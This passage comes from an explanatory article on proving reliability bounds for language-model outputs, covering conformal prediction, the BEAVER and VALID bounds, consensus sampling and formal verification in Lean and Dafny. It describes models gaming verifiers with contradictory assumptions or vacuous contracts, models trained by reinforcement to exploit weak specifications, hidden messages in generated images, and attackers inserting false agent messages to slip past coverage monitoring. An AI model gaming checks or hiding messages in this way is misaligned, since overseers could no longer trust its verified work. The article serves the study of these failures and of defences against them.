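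*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for predicting a mean or a median. The theorem does not cover inputs that have a positive probability of recurring exactly, which include every written prompt. This exception hardly helps in practice, because most long prompts will never appear in any calibration set. A guarantee for each prompt has to use other information, such as the model's own probabilities.

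Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker promise, which is coverage for every group that makes up at least a given share of the population. A simple way to keep it is to set a much stricter overall target. If at most 1% of all answers are wrong, then in any group that makes up a tenth of the cases the error rate is at most

$$\frac{0.01}{0.10} = 10\%$$

so 90% coverage for all such groups takes 99% coverage overall, with much larger sets. Barber and colleagues proved that essentially no method can do better if the promise extends to every possible group of that size. A useful guarantee is possible if it covers only a limited collection of groups, such as patients who resemble one another.

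### When only the settings change

A company can keep the same model and the same kind of invoices and still lose the guarantee. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only the temperature and the quantization (storing a model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory) between calibration and use. Operators change both settings for practical reasons, such as fitting a model onto a smaller machine.

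The scores depend on the model's probabilities, which change with the temperature. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to one answer and 0.3 to another at temperature 1, and calibration has set the cut-off at 0.2, so both answers are in the set. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, which gives 0.84 and 0.16. The second answer is now below the cut-off and is excluded from the set, although the model itself is unchanged and still ranks the two answers in the same order.

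The audit tested eight models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four benchmarks with a fixed list of answers, using three levels of quantization and four temperatures. The target was 90% coverage. In the main experiment, the models were quantized to 4 bits and ran at temperature 0.5, while the calibration used each of the twelve combinations of quantization and temperature in turn. The table gives average coverage across the eight models for three of the benchmarks.

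| Benchmark | Calibrated with the same settings | Average over the 11 other settings | Worst of the 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts into 14 categories) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On the fourth benchmark, which covers mobile phone commands, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target, but six of the eight models fell below the target under the worst calibration.

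The size of the loss was hard to predict. Under the worst calibration, coverage on DBpedia-14 was 22% for one model and 89% for another, averaged over the four temperatures in use. In other cases a mismatch raised coverage above the target. Doula and Mühlhäuser found the largest losses at low temperatures and concluded that quantization can make them worse. The effect of quantization alone is less clear, because the mismatched calibrations in the main comparisons also differed in temperature.

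Mixing calibration cases from all twelve settings did not solve the problem, and coverage on MMLU-Pro was still only 68.6%. A more cautious method calculates a separate threshold for each setting and uses the highest. This brought coverage back to the target almost everywhere, but it made the sets larger. But the method protects only against settings the company has included, and a customer of a hosted model may not know which settings the provider uses or when they change.

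These models were small, and the scores came from the probabilities they assigned to a fixed list of answers. A score based on agreement between repeated answers would also depend on temperature, since lowering it makes the answers more alike.

### When other agents' answers are in the prompt

The text around a question can have the same effect as a change of settings. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) studied systems of models that read one another's answers. They calibrated four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. Then they asked similar questions with a made-up conversation in the prompt, in which six messages from other participants all gave the same wrong answer.

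Coverage fell from 90.0% to 73.9%. The wrong answers in the conversation lowered the model's probability for the right answer, often by enough to push it out of the prediction set. When the other participants disagreed with one another, or all gave the right answer, coverage rose to about 94%. In further runs with six models and seven kinds of task, unanimous wrong answers reduced coverage to 69.8%.

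Coverage again fell more on some questions than on average. Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities to form one system, and looked at the tenth of questions on which the system's confidence in the right answer was just high enough for the set to include it. Coverage of these questions dropped from 87.3% to 47.4%, while coverage of all questions was 75.7%.

An attacker can make the problem much harder to notice by adding the false messages only to some questions. In one experiment, Hu and Su targeted the 10% of questions on which the system reported the least confidence. Coverage on those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, but overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%. Someone monitoring overall coverage could easily mistake that drop for normal variation between calibration sets.

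They also tested a safeguard from earlier work, which acts on an answer if it is the only one in the prediction set and otherwise refers the question to a person. When the false messages changed the combined system's first choice from right to wrong, the safeguard acted on the wrong answer 12.1% of the time. The figure was 71.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, which was the largest model tested and the most confident before any messages appeared.

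Coverage under pressure differed widely between models. With a separate threshold for each, it was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B and 90% for Gemma-2-9B. Even for Gemma, coverage was only 71% on the questions that had been just above its threshold. The best predictor of the loss of coverage was how often a model changed its answer under pressure, which a company can measure before choosing a model.

Calibrating on questions that already include the false messages restores coverage to 90.0%. The average set then grows from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options, so the safeguard acts by itself on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% in normal use. Hu and Su argue that this is not a practical defence, because a company that knew which questions were under attack could remove the messages. A company that didn't know could use the stricter threshold for every question, but then the sets would be larger and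 the safeguard would act by itself less often even when there is no attack. The bound would also cover only the kind of message used in calibration, and an attacker can write a different kind.

### Correcting for a change of subject

Some changes are easier to correct, such as a known change in the mix of cases. Suppose 90 of 100 past invoices came from domestic suppliers and 10 from foreign ones, and the company now expects equal numbers of each. Foreign invoices would rise from 10% to 50% of the total, so each past foreign invoice should count five times. Domestic invoices would fall from 90% to 50%, so each past one should count about 0.56 times. The company can then choose its threshold from the weighted scores.

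The weights have a cost, because a few cases now carry much of the evidence. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of past case $i$. Here it comes to 36, so the 100 weighted invoices are worth about as much as 36 equally weighted ones.

Nobody can simply count the kinds of prompts written in ordinary language, so in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate the weights. They convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings. They then train a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones. An old prompt that the classifier labels as new gets a high weight because it resembles the new cases.

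The program also reserves some weight for the unknown new case, as if its score were infinitely high. In the invoice example, Lin and colleagues' default would reserve 5, the largest weight of any past case. The past cases have a combined weight of 100, so the total is 105. For 90% coverage, the threshold has to be high enough to include past cases with a combined weight of 94.5, which is 90% of that total. This makes the program more cautious when only a few past cases resemble the new ones.

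The experiments used 16 open models and multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects, with calibration on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model had pairs with coverage well below the 90% target, and for several models more than half of the pairs missed it. Weighting raised the median coverage of every model and left fewer pairs below the target. It helped most where coverage had been lowest, and it made the prediction sets modestly larger.

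The improvement comes with a weaker guarantee. Lin and colleagues proved that

$$\text{coverage} \ge 1 - \alpha - \text{shift term}$$

where the shift term measures how far the scores of the weighted past cases differ in distribution from those of the new ones. A company can't calculate this term without known answers to new prompts, which are exactly what it lacks. The term is small if prompts with similar embeddings also have similar scores. The method therefore assumes that the embedding captures whatever makes a question hard for the model. It also needs a batch of prompts from the new subject before it can set a threshold. If the scores behave very differently on the new subject, coverage can still fall well below the target.

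Weighting also can't fix the other two failures. Hu and Su point out that when the questions are the same as before, every past case gets a weight of 1 and the threshold doesn't change. The same is true when only the temperature or quantization changes. The company then has to run the model again on its past cases under the new conditions. This takes fairly little work for expense categories, because the right category of an old invoice hasn't changed. For free text, the model will write new claims, and someone has to check them all.

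## Can a bound be proved from the model's own probabilities?

Anyone who can read a model's token probabilities can prove bounds on how likely it is to write certain text. For a single prompt, a program can add up the probabilities of possible replies to get a bound that holds with certainty instead of 95% confidence. Bounds that hold for every prompt also exist, but they limit one output at a time and depend on a second model. Neither kind of bound guarantees that the text is true.

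### Adding up the possible replies

The possible replies to a prompt form a tree that branches at each token, and a reply's probability is the product of the token probabilities along its path. With about 150,000 tokens to choose from at every step, no program can visit the whole tree. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that visits the most probable parts first and tracks the total probability of the rest.

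The program starts with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1 on the probability that the reply satisfies a given rule. At each step it takes the most probable text it hasn't dealt with yet. If the text is unfinished, the model computes the probability of each possible next token, and the program replaces the text with its one-token continuations. If the text is a complete reply, the program checks it against the rule. It adds the reply's probability to the lower bound if the reply satisfies the rule, and subtracts it from the upper bound if the reply violates the rule.

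In the paper's example, a user asks for a command that shows all files in the current directory, including hidden ones. The rule forbids any reply that contains `rm` (delete), `chmod` (change permissions) or `/etc/passwd` (the list of user accounts). The program resolves four complete replies:

| Reply | Probability | Rule | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ls -la` | 0.30 | Satisfied | 0.30 | 1.00 |
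| `ls` | 0.18 | Satisfied | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| `echo ~` | 0.10 | Satisfied | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| `rm -rf /home` | 0.09 | Violated | 0.58 | 0.91 |

It then stops, because every remaining text has a probability below the chosen tolerance of 0.08. The lower bound treats all the remaining texts as violations and the upper bound treats none as violations, so the true value must lie in between. The gap between the bounds is 0.33, the combined probability of the remaining texts.

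The program can easily close some of that gap by also checking unfinished texts. Unfinished texts with a combined probability of 0.08 already contain `rm` or `chmod`, and nothing the model writes next can remove those words, so the upper bound falls to 0.83.

The rule can be any check that uses only the reply and always gives the same result for the same text. It could be a search for forbidden words, a program that looks for insecure code, or another language model run deterministically. The bound applies to the checker's results, even when they are wrong.

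### How it compares with sampling

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts for each of three tasks, whose rules forbade leaking real email addresses, writing insecure code and writing toxic text. Every prompt included instructions meant to provoke a violation. The researchers called a prompt risky if the program proved that the model would satisfy the rule less than 90% of the time, and safe if it proved that the model would satisfy the rule at least 90% of the time. The table compares the results for the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, with those of a program that draws replies at random.

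| Task | BEAVER: risky / safe / undecided | Sampling: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 151 / 133 / 16 | 151 / 136 / 13 |
| Insecure code | 155 / 25 / 120 | 130 / 21 / 149 |
| Toxic text | 279 / 1 / 20 | 34 / 0 / 266 |

Across the five models, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many toxicity prompts risky as sampling did, with less than a quarter of the computation. The size of that advantage depends on the sampling method used for comparison, which also had to prove its bounds. It therefore lowered its upper bound by the exact probability of each distinct reply it drew and ignored how often violations came up. Toxic replies come in many wordings, each improbable, so this barely lowers the bound. BEAVER can discard all replies that share a beginning as soon as that beginning is toxic.

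[Ordinary statistical testing](#) would have been enough for many of these prompts. The computing budget allowed about 78 replies of 32 tokens, and on average at least 76% of Llama's probability went to toxic text. If most of 78 random replies are toxic, one can conclude without a proof that the rate exceeds 10%. BEAVER is more useful when someone needs certainty, or when a few short replies have most of the probability. On the email task, BEAVER reached almost the same verdicts as sampling with about a thirteenth of the computation.

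*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) presents a search for harmful replies that are too rare for sampling to find. The method uses examples of harmful and harmless replies to compute a direction in the model's internal values that is associated with harm, and uses this direction to steer the search. Every harmful reply found adds its true probability to a lower bound on harm, so the bound holds even if the steering is wrong. The method can prove that a prompt is dangerous, but not that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with the steered search on 50 toxicity prompts for Gemma-3-12B, giving both the same budget. BEAVER proved 47 prompts risky, and the steered search proved 20.

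### Why the proof covers only the prompts examined

A different prompt changes the probabilities throughout the tree, so the program has to start again. Each run takes about two minutes for code or toxic text, even with replies capped at 32 tokens. Longer replies spread the probability over far more texts. For Qwen3-4B, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 required 28 times as much computation and only reduced the number of undecided code prompts from 176 to 99, out of 300.

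For reasoning models, which write far more than 32 tokens before they answer, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains of reasoning for each of ten prompts and bounded only the answer that followed each chain. With one model, 164 chains contained draft code that passed the security rule, but the program proved the answer risky after 80 of them. In the cases they inspected, the draft had stopped before the insecure line. The proof covers only the answer given a particular chain, so how often such chains occur must again be estimated by sampling.

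Sampling can also extend the results to a population of prompts. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the hostile prompts in the email collection were risky for each of the five models. That figure applies only to that collection, and an attacker can write a prompt that isn't in it.

The bounds also assume sampling at temperature 1 and access to the model's probabilities, which most customers of hosted models don't have. The rounding effects that change replies at temperature zero can also slightly change the probabilities in the sums.

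### A limit for every prompt

An attacker chooses the prompt, so a useful limit has to hold for every prompt. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) gives such a limit for systems with a narrow purpose, such as a health chatbot that should not help with tax fraud. In the paper, a system is certified for an output $y$ if its probability of writing $y$ stays below a stated number $\epsilon_y$ for every possible prompt. A domain certificate extends this to a set of forbidden outputs, with a single number $\epsilon$ that limits the probability of each one.

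The VALID algorithm adds a small guide model that is trained only on permitted text and isn't given the prompt. The large model generates a reply, and VALID compares the probabilities that the two models assign to it. If the large model's probability is far higher than the guide's, VALID rejects the reply and has the large model generate another. After $T$ rejections, it abstains.

Let $L(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the large model writes $y$ after prompt $x$, and $G(y)$ the probability that the guide writes $y$. Let $N$ be the number of tokens in $y$, and $k$ a threshold that the operator chooses. The program accepts $y$ only if

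$$\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN, \quad\text{which means}\quad L(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN}\,G(y)$$

If $y$ fails this test, the program never returns it. If $y$ passes, each attempt returns it with a probability of at most $L(y \mid x)$, which is no more than $2^{kN} G(y)$. There are at most $T$ attempts, so for the combined system $M$,

$$M(y \mid x) \le T \cdot 2^{kN} \cdot G(y)$$

The prompt $x$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so no prompt can raise the limit.

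Suppose the large model gives each token of a ten-token reply a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 if the reply is on topic and 0.01 if it is off topic, so the large model's probability per token is 2 times the guide's for an on-topic reply and 10 times for an off-topic one. With $k = 2$, the program allows a ratio of up to 4 per token, so it accepts the on-topic reply and rejects the off-topic one. A hostile prompt that made the large model certain to write the off-topic reply would only increase the ratio. The attacker does best by keeping the large model's probability for that reply exactly at the limit, which for one attempt is $4^{10} \times 0.01^{10}$, or about one in $10^{14}$.

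### How tight the limit is and what it costs

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. The large models had 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the guides had 34 to 184 million. With $k$ set so that the program wrongly rejected 10% of permitted texts, the limit was below $10^{-10}$ for 95% of the off-topic texts in all three tests.

Bringing every off-topic text in the test set below a limit is harder, because the worst one determines $k$. With a limit of $10^{-5}$, the medical system wrongly rejected 15% of permitted texts. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, an answer counted only if the large model was right and the program accepted the correct written answer. The score fell from 73.4% without a limit to 66.7% at $10^{-5}$ and 47.7% at $10^{-10}$.

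A system that handles ten requests a second receives about 315 million a year. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about $10^{-9}$ to keep an off-topic reply to about once a year. At $10^{-5}$, a persistent attacker could obtain the same reply about 3,000 times a year. So the limit of $10^{-5}$ is too weak for such a system, although it lost few useful answers. A limit of $10^{-10}$ lost about a third of the correct answers.

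A more serious weakness is that the limit applies to each output separately. There are many ways to explain tax fraud, and if a trillion of them each have a limit of $10^{-10}$, the limits add up to 100, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. Emde and colleagues can't compute the sum over all forbidden outputs, or even list them, so they report the worst case in a finite test set. An attacker who will accept any working explanation may therefore have a chance of success far above the limit for a single output.

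Leaving the prompt out of the guide also means that it can't separate on-topic from off-topic answers when only the question names the subject. A tax chatbot should be able to answer "Once a year" when someone asks how often a tax report is due, but the guide would treat that answer the same way if the question were how often to shower. Emde and colleagues suggest training the large model to repeat the subject in its answers, which would let the guide reject off-topic ones.

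### Comparing a model with one that never saw the work

VALID adapts an earlier method for copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted to limit the chance that a model reproduces a protected work from its training data. They compare the model with a "safe" one trained without that work. A model $p$ is $k$-near access-free if, for every protected work $C$, every prompt $x$ and every output $y$,

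$$p(y \mid x) \le 2^{k} \cdot \text{safe}_C(y \mid x)$$

Here $k$ applies to the whole output, whatever its length. Adding up both sides of the bound over all outputs similar to $C$ therefore limits the probability of the whole set, which VALID can't do. The model is at most $2^k$ times as likely to produce something similar to $C$ as a model that never saw $C$. For a long work, the probability that the second model produces something similar should be tiny unless the prompt contains the text.

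One way to build such a model is to split the training data in two, so that each protected work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. The combined model gives every output the lower of the two models' probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. Suppose each model outputs a protected text from its own half 50% of the time, and otherwise both produce the same ordinary texts with the same probabilities. The lower probability of each protected text is zero, so the combined model never outputs either one. The lower probabilities of the ordinary texts add up to 0.5, and rescaling doubles them, so $k$ is 1. If the two models' outputs barely overlapped, the rescaling factor would be too large for the guarantee to be useful.

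Vyas and colleagues tested a related method on small images, after adding many copies of two pictures to the training data. The method rejected 3.5% of the original model's images, and none of 2,000 images from the protected model were copies. The proven factor was $2^{501}$, but this still gives a useful bound on exact copies because they estimate that a safe model would produce one with a probability of only about $2^{-7680}$. They have no such estimate for images that are similar but not identical, which copyright also covers.

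The limit also covers only one prompt at a time. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that a near access-free model can still let a user recover a protected work word for word, by leaking a few bits in each reply to a fixed series of prompts. With some training methods, a single prompt describing the work's ideas can be enough to recover it. These are constructed cases, and Cohen accepts that the method may protect well in many practical settings. Cohen also credits Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann with the legal objection that someone who copied a work can't defend themselves by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else.

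### Requiring several models to agree

Near access-freeness needs a model known to be safe for each work. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) assume only that some models in a group are safe, without knowing which. They are concerned with harm that nobody can find by inspecting the output, such as a secret message hidden in a picture.

The operator chooses $s$, the number of models assumed to be safe, and $R$, the maximum number of rounds. In each round, the program picks a model at random, takes an output $y$ from it, and asks every model for its probability of $y$. It accepts $y$ with probability

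$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities of } y}{\text{average of all the probabilities of } y}$$

and abstains if it has accepted nothing after $R$ rounds. Suppose that one of three models gives a sabotaged program a probability of 0.5 and the other two give it one in a million. With $s = 2$, the program accepts it about 6 times in a million when it comes up. If all three give an output the same probability, the program always accepts it.

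The proof is short. A round proposes $y$ with a probability equal to the denominator, so it proposes and accepts $y$ with a probability equal to the numerator. The numerator is never more than the average probability of $y$ among the $s$ safest models. Adding this up over all unsafe outputs and at most $R$ rounds gives

$$\text{risk} \le R \times \text{average risk of the } s \text{ safest models}$$

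This holds for any definition of "unsafe", even one that nobody has written down.

The program may abstain, and how often it does depends on how much the safe models' probabilities overlap. With three models and an overlap of 0.2 between the two safe ones, the probability of abstaining after $R$ rounds is at most $0.9^R$. Getting this bound below 1% takes 44 rounds, which also multiplies the permitted risk by 44. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that uses failed rounds to identify unsafe models.

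Kalai and colleagues tried consensus sampling on 30 image prompts, with one of three sources hiding a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time, while consensus sampling never did. With four rounds, it also never abstained. But the other two sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. Separately trained language models may overlap very little, and the overlap can shrink exponentially as the output gets longer. The method looks more practical for short answers, such as yes or no.

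### Why these limits do not cover truth

In the shell example, the lower bound of 0.58 includes 0.18 for `ls`, which doesn't show hidden files, and 0.10 for `echo ~`, which only prints the name of the user's home folder. Both satisfy the rule without doing what the user asked. A stricter rule could exclude them, because someone can say in advance which commands would work. For a new invoice, the corresponding rule would be "the reply is 1240.50", and a company that could write that rule wouldn't need the model. The company knows the totals on past invoices, so BEAVER could calculate exactly how likely the model was to write each one. Extending those results to new invoices takes a random sample, as in any test.

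VALID has the same problem because a wrong total is still permitted text. A guide trained on invoice totals has no basis for assigning 1240.50 a higher probability than 1340.50, and Emde and colleagues warn that a small guide may not distinguish a sentence from its opposite. Near access-freeness also permits any falsehood that isn't a copy.

Consensus sampling comes closest to a bound on truth, since "unsafe" can mean "wrong". If the two most accurate of three models each misread an invoice 1% of the time, four rounds of sampling return a wrong total at most 4% of the time. But the 1% has to come from evidence other than the models' own probabilities. If two of the models always return the subtotal instead of the total, the formula gives no useful limit, and their agreement makes the program more likely to return the wrong number.

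### Verifying the network itself

All these methods run the model and use the probabilities it produces. A more ambitious approach would analyse the model's parameters (weights) and prove a property for every input at once. Researchers have built tools that do this, called verifiers, for other neural networks. A verifier takes a set of inputs and a required property, and tries to prove that the network's output has that property for every input in the set. For example, it might try to prove that no small change to a picture alters the label the network gives it.

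Wadhwa and colleagues report that researchers generally consider sound verification of language models infeasible because the models are so large. Most existing verifiers also assume a network that computes one fixed output from its input, whereas a language model's reply comes from a long series of random draws. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a proof for every prompt would have to cover about $6 \times 10^{51}$ prompts of ten tokens alone.

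BEAVER could handle a model with 70 billion parameters because it never analyses the weights. The number of times it must run the model depends on how widely the probability spreads over possible replies, not on the number of parameters. Nazeri and colleagues likewise note that the size of the tree of replies depends only on the vocabulary and the length of the reply. A larger model needs more computation for each run but doesn't add branches to the tree.

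## Can a separate checker make the output safe to rely on?

A separate checker can make an output safe to rely on if someone can write a specification of exactly what counts as correct and a program can test for it. A checker is sound if every output it accepts meets the specification. A downstream system that uses only accepted outputs depends on the checker and the specification being right, rather than on the model. In recent experiments, the specification has usually been the weaker of the two.

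Suppose a program asks a model for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, and the model replies "83 and 97". The program multiplies them, gets 8,051 and accepts the answer. The multiplication proves the answer correct whether the model reasoned, guessed or copied the numbers from an attacker. A poor model may make the program reject more answers, perhaps all of them, but it can't make the program accept a wrong one. Unlike an error rate measured in a test, this bound applies to each accepted answer.

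Few tasks have a complete test for correctness. For an invoice, a program can check that the line items and the tax add up to the total. This catches a model that reports the subtotal as the total every time, an error that asking the model repeatedly can't reveal. But if the model also leaves out the tax line, the remaining figures add up and the wrong total passes. The checker still meets its specification, which only requires the figures to add up.

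### What a proof checker verifies

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel is a small program that checks every step of a proof, no matter who or what wrote it. This lets mathematicians rely on proofs that nobody has read in full.

In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. According to Anthropic, they took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a larger proof, of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. About 100 mathematicians wrote the human proof, which is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents for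 24 days to produce a proof of about 43.1 million lines. Axiom also had to resolve 34 noteworthy problems that the work uncovered in the published arguments before the proof would pass.

Someone still has to read the statement that those 43 million lines prove, though not the lines themselves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, shows how a statement can be wrong. It defines a version of Fermat's Last Theorem for all natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$. This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean still compiles the definition because the statement is well-formed.

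That mistake would be noticed when every attempt at a proof failed. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. If the definition required $n$ to be both at least 3 and less than 3, there would be no cases to prove, and the checker would accept a very short proof.

The statement of Fermat's theorem fits on one line, and Anthropic used a program to confirm that it matches the one in Mathlib, a library that human experts check. The statement of the classification is much harder to inspect because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and most of the 26 exceptional groups on its list are not yet in Mathlib. Xena reports knowing of nobody who claims to have checked those definitions carefully, and calls the proof by far the strongest evidence that they are correct. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list, and the list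 could not be proved complete. The proof is weaker evidence that no definition is too loose, because a list that admits extra groups is easier to prove complete.

A reader also has to look for gaps that the author has left on purpose. Lean accepts the word `sorry` in place of a missing proof, with a warning, and lets authors add their own axioms. It can also list everything a theorem assumes. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports three standard axioms and no `sorry`. Running the check can also take a lot of memory. Xena's author ran out of it on the Fermat proof and could compile the proof only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The kernel can contain mistakes too, and Lean has had at least one soundness bug.

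The label "checked in Lean" may also refer to a different theorem from the one in the headline. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena counts 290 results that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proves a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than that, but a program that accepted any paper whose Lean code compiled would have counted the conjecture as checked. To avoid this, the downstream system has to supply the theorem statement itself and accept only a proof of that exact statement.

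### A sorting program that returns nothing

The same approach works for software. In the programming language Dafny, a developer writes a contract next to the code, with the caller's duties after `requires` and the program's guarantees after `ensures`. The verifier turns the code and contract into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. If the verifier accepts the program, the guarantees hold for every permitted input.

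The guarantee is only as good as the contract. This Dafny program is supposed to sort a list of numbers:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line requires each number in the result to be no larger than any number after it. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no numbers to compare, so it satisfies the contract and the verifier accepts the program.

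Requiring the result to have the same length as the input doesn't help much, because the program could turn 5, 3, 7 into 0, 0, 0. The contract also needs `ensures multiset(a) == multiset(b)`, which requires both lists to contain the same numbers, each the same number of times. The only sorted result that meets this condition is 3, 5, 7.

Gaps are easy to spot in a one-line contract but harder to spot in real specifications, which are longer. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the company Harmonic that 10% of the specifications in Verina, an existing benchmark, contained errors, even though Verina's creators had validated them with test cases. For some of the hardest tasks in their own benchmark, Zhao and colleagues therefore showed that removing any clause from the specification would allow an unintended result.

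### How often verified programs do what was asked

ALGOVERI contains 77 textbook algorithms, such as sorting methods and searches through networks. Experts wrote equivalent specifications for each in Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verifier for Rust. A model had to write the program and whatever else the verifier needed to complete the proof, and could revise its work in response to error messages. A language model then judged whether each accepted program implemented the requested algorithm.

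| Model | Language | Accepted by the verifier | Also judged to be what was asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Flash | Dafny | 55.8% | 40.3% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | Verus | 26.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | Lean | 9.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Dafny | 49.4% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Verus | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Lean | 23.4% | 11.7% |

Newer models would probably solve far more of these tasks, but the difference between the last two columns would still matter. For Gemini in Dafny, it is 12 of 43 accepted programs. Zhao and colleagues found two main causes. Some programs got around the verifier, for example by including a contradictory assumption, from which anything can be proved. Others used a simpler algorithm than the one requested. These simpler programs may be correct but slower, so the gap may overstate how many verified programs give wrong answers. The judge can also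 make mistakes.

A program can block most of the cheating. In *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026), a model revised each program up to 20 times using the verifier's messages. Software rejected any attempt that removed part of the original contract or used a command that skips a proof. Another language model looked for subtler tricks, such as redefining a condition so that it is always true. This procedure produced verified programs for 56.4% of 250 competition problems, compared with 11.6% for single attempts by GPT-5.5.

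Breen and colleagues then translated the verified programs into Python and ran the competitions' own tests. Of 127 programs for easy and medium problems, 38 passed and 89 ran out of time or memory. None failed because of a wrong answer, as the proofs had guaranteed. The translation caused part of the slowness, but the specifications also didn't include any speed requirements. A downstream system with the same time and memory limits would still have had to reject 70% of the programs.

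"Verified" can also mean that the verifier had almost nothing to prove. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, separate three ways in which verified code can fail. The verifier may reject the program. It may accept a program whose contract never refers to the specification. Or the contract may refer to a specification that doesn't capture what the user wanted. They illustrate the last two with a program that should return the largest number in a list:

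| Specification | What the program's contract guarantees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defines the largest number correctly | Nothing about the largest number | Accepted, whatever number it returns |
| Requires only a number of at least 0 | That the specification holds | Accepted, although it returns 0 for 5, 3, 7 |

To measure the second failure, they reproduced an earlier system that writes Python programs by way of Dafny, using Claude Opus 4.7 as the model. On HumanEval, a set of simple programming tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of 1,640 attempts. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a contract that referred to a named specification, and 94.7% had no `ensures` line. The example in the prompt had none either, so the model was following instructions. A contract can be meaningful without naming a separate specification, but very few of these programs had such a contract.

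Most of the programs were still correct, judging by HumanEval's basic tests, which 92.6% of the attempts passed. The verifier had proved little more than that the programs were well formed and would finish, so reporting only the 99.1% would have wrongly suggested that it had proved them correct.

To study the third failure, Vempaty and colleagues used their own system, which rejects contracts that don't refer to the specification. Among Rust programs in which every part was verified, 11.5% of 1,080 still failed hidden tests on one set of problems, and 14.8% of 1,545 did on another. Weak specifications are the obvious explanation, but errors in the translation into Rust or in the tests could also have caused these failures.

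One remedy is to test the specification. A program turns the guarantee into a runnable check and runs it on outputs known to be right and outputs known to be wrong. The weak rule for the largest number would fail because it accepts 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7. Vempaty and colleagues applied this and three related checks to 1,316 programs that had been verified and had passed their tests, and only 40.7% passed all four.

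Weak specifications matter more when a model has been trained to satisfy the verifier, because the easiest way for it to succeed can be to exploit a gap that an honest programmer would never notice. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded open models for Dafny programs that the verifier accepted. The reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to exploit gaps in the specifications instead of solving the problems. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks, training with several attempts per task raised the share of verified programs from 9.7% to 31.1%.

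### Translating ordinary language into logic

Companies' rules are usually written in ordinary language, which solvers can't process. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, a commercial service since August 2025, use language models to translate a policy and a chatbot's answer into logic, and a solver to compare them. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how the service works.

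A model first turns the policy document into variables and rules. For instance, "The admission fee in the low season is 75% of the regular fee" becomes a formula with a variable for the season and one for the fee. Experts at the company can inspect, test and correct these rules before anyone uses them. For each chatbot answer, three language models then separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. A solver compares the translations, and by default the service continues only if all three agree.

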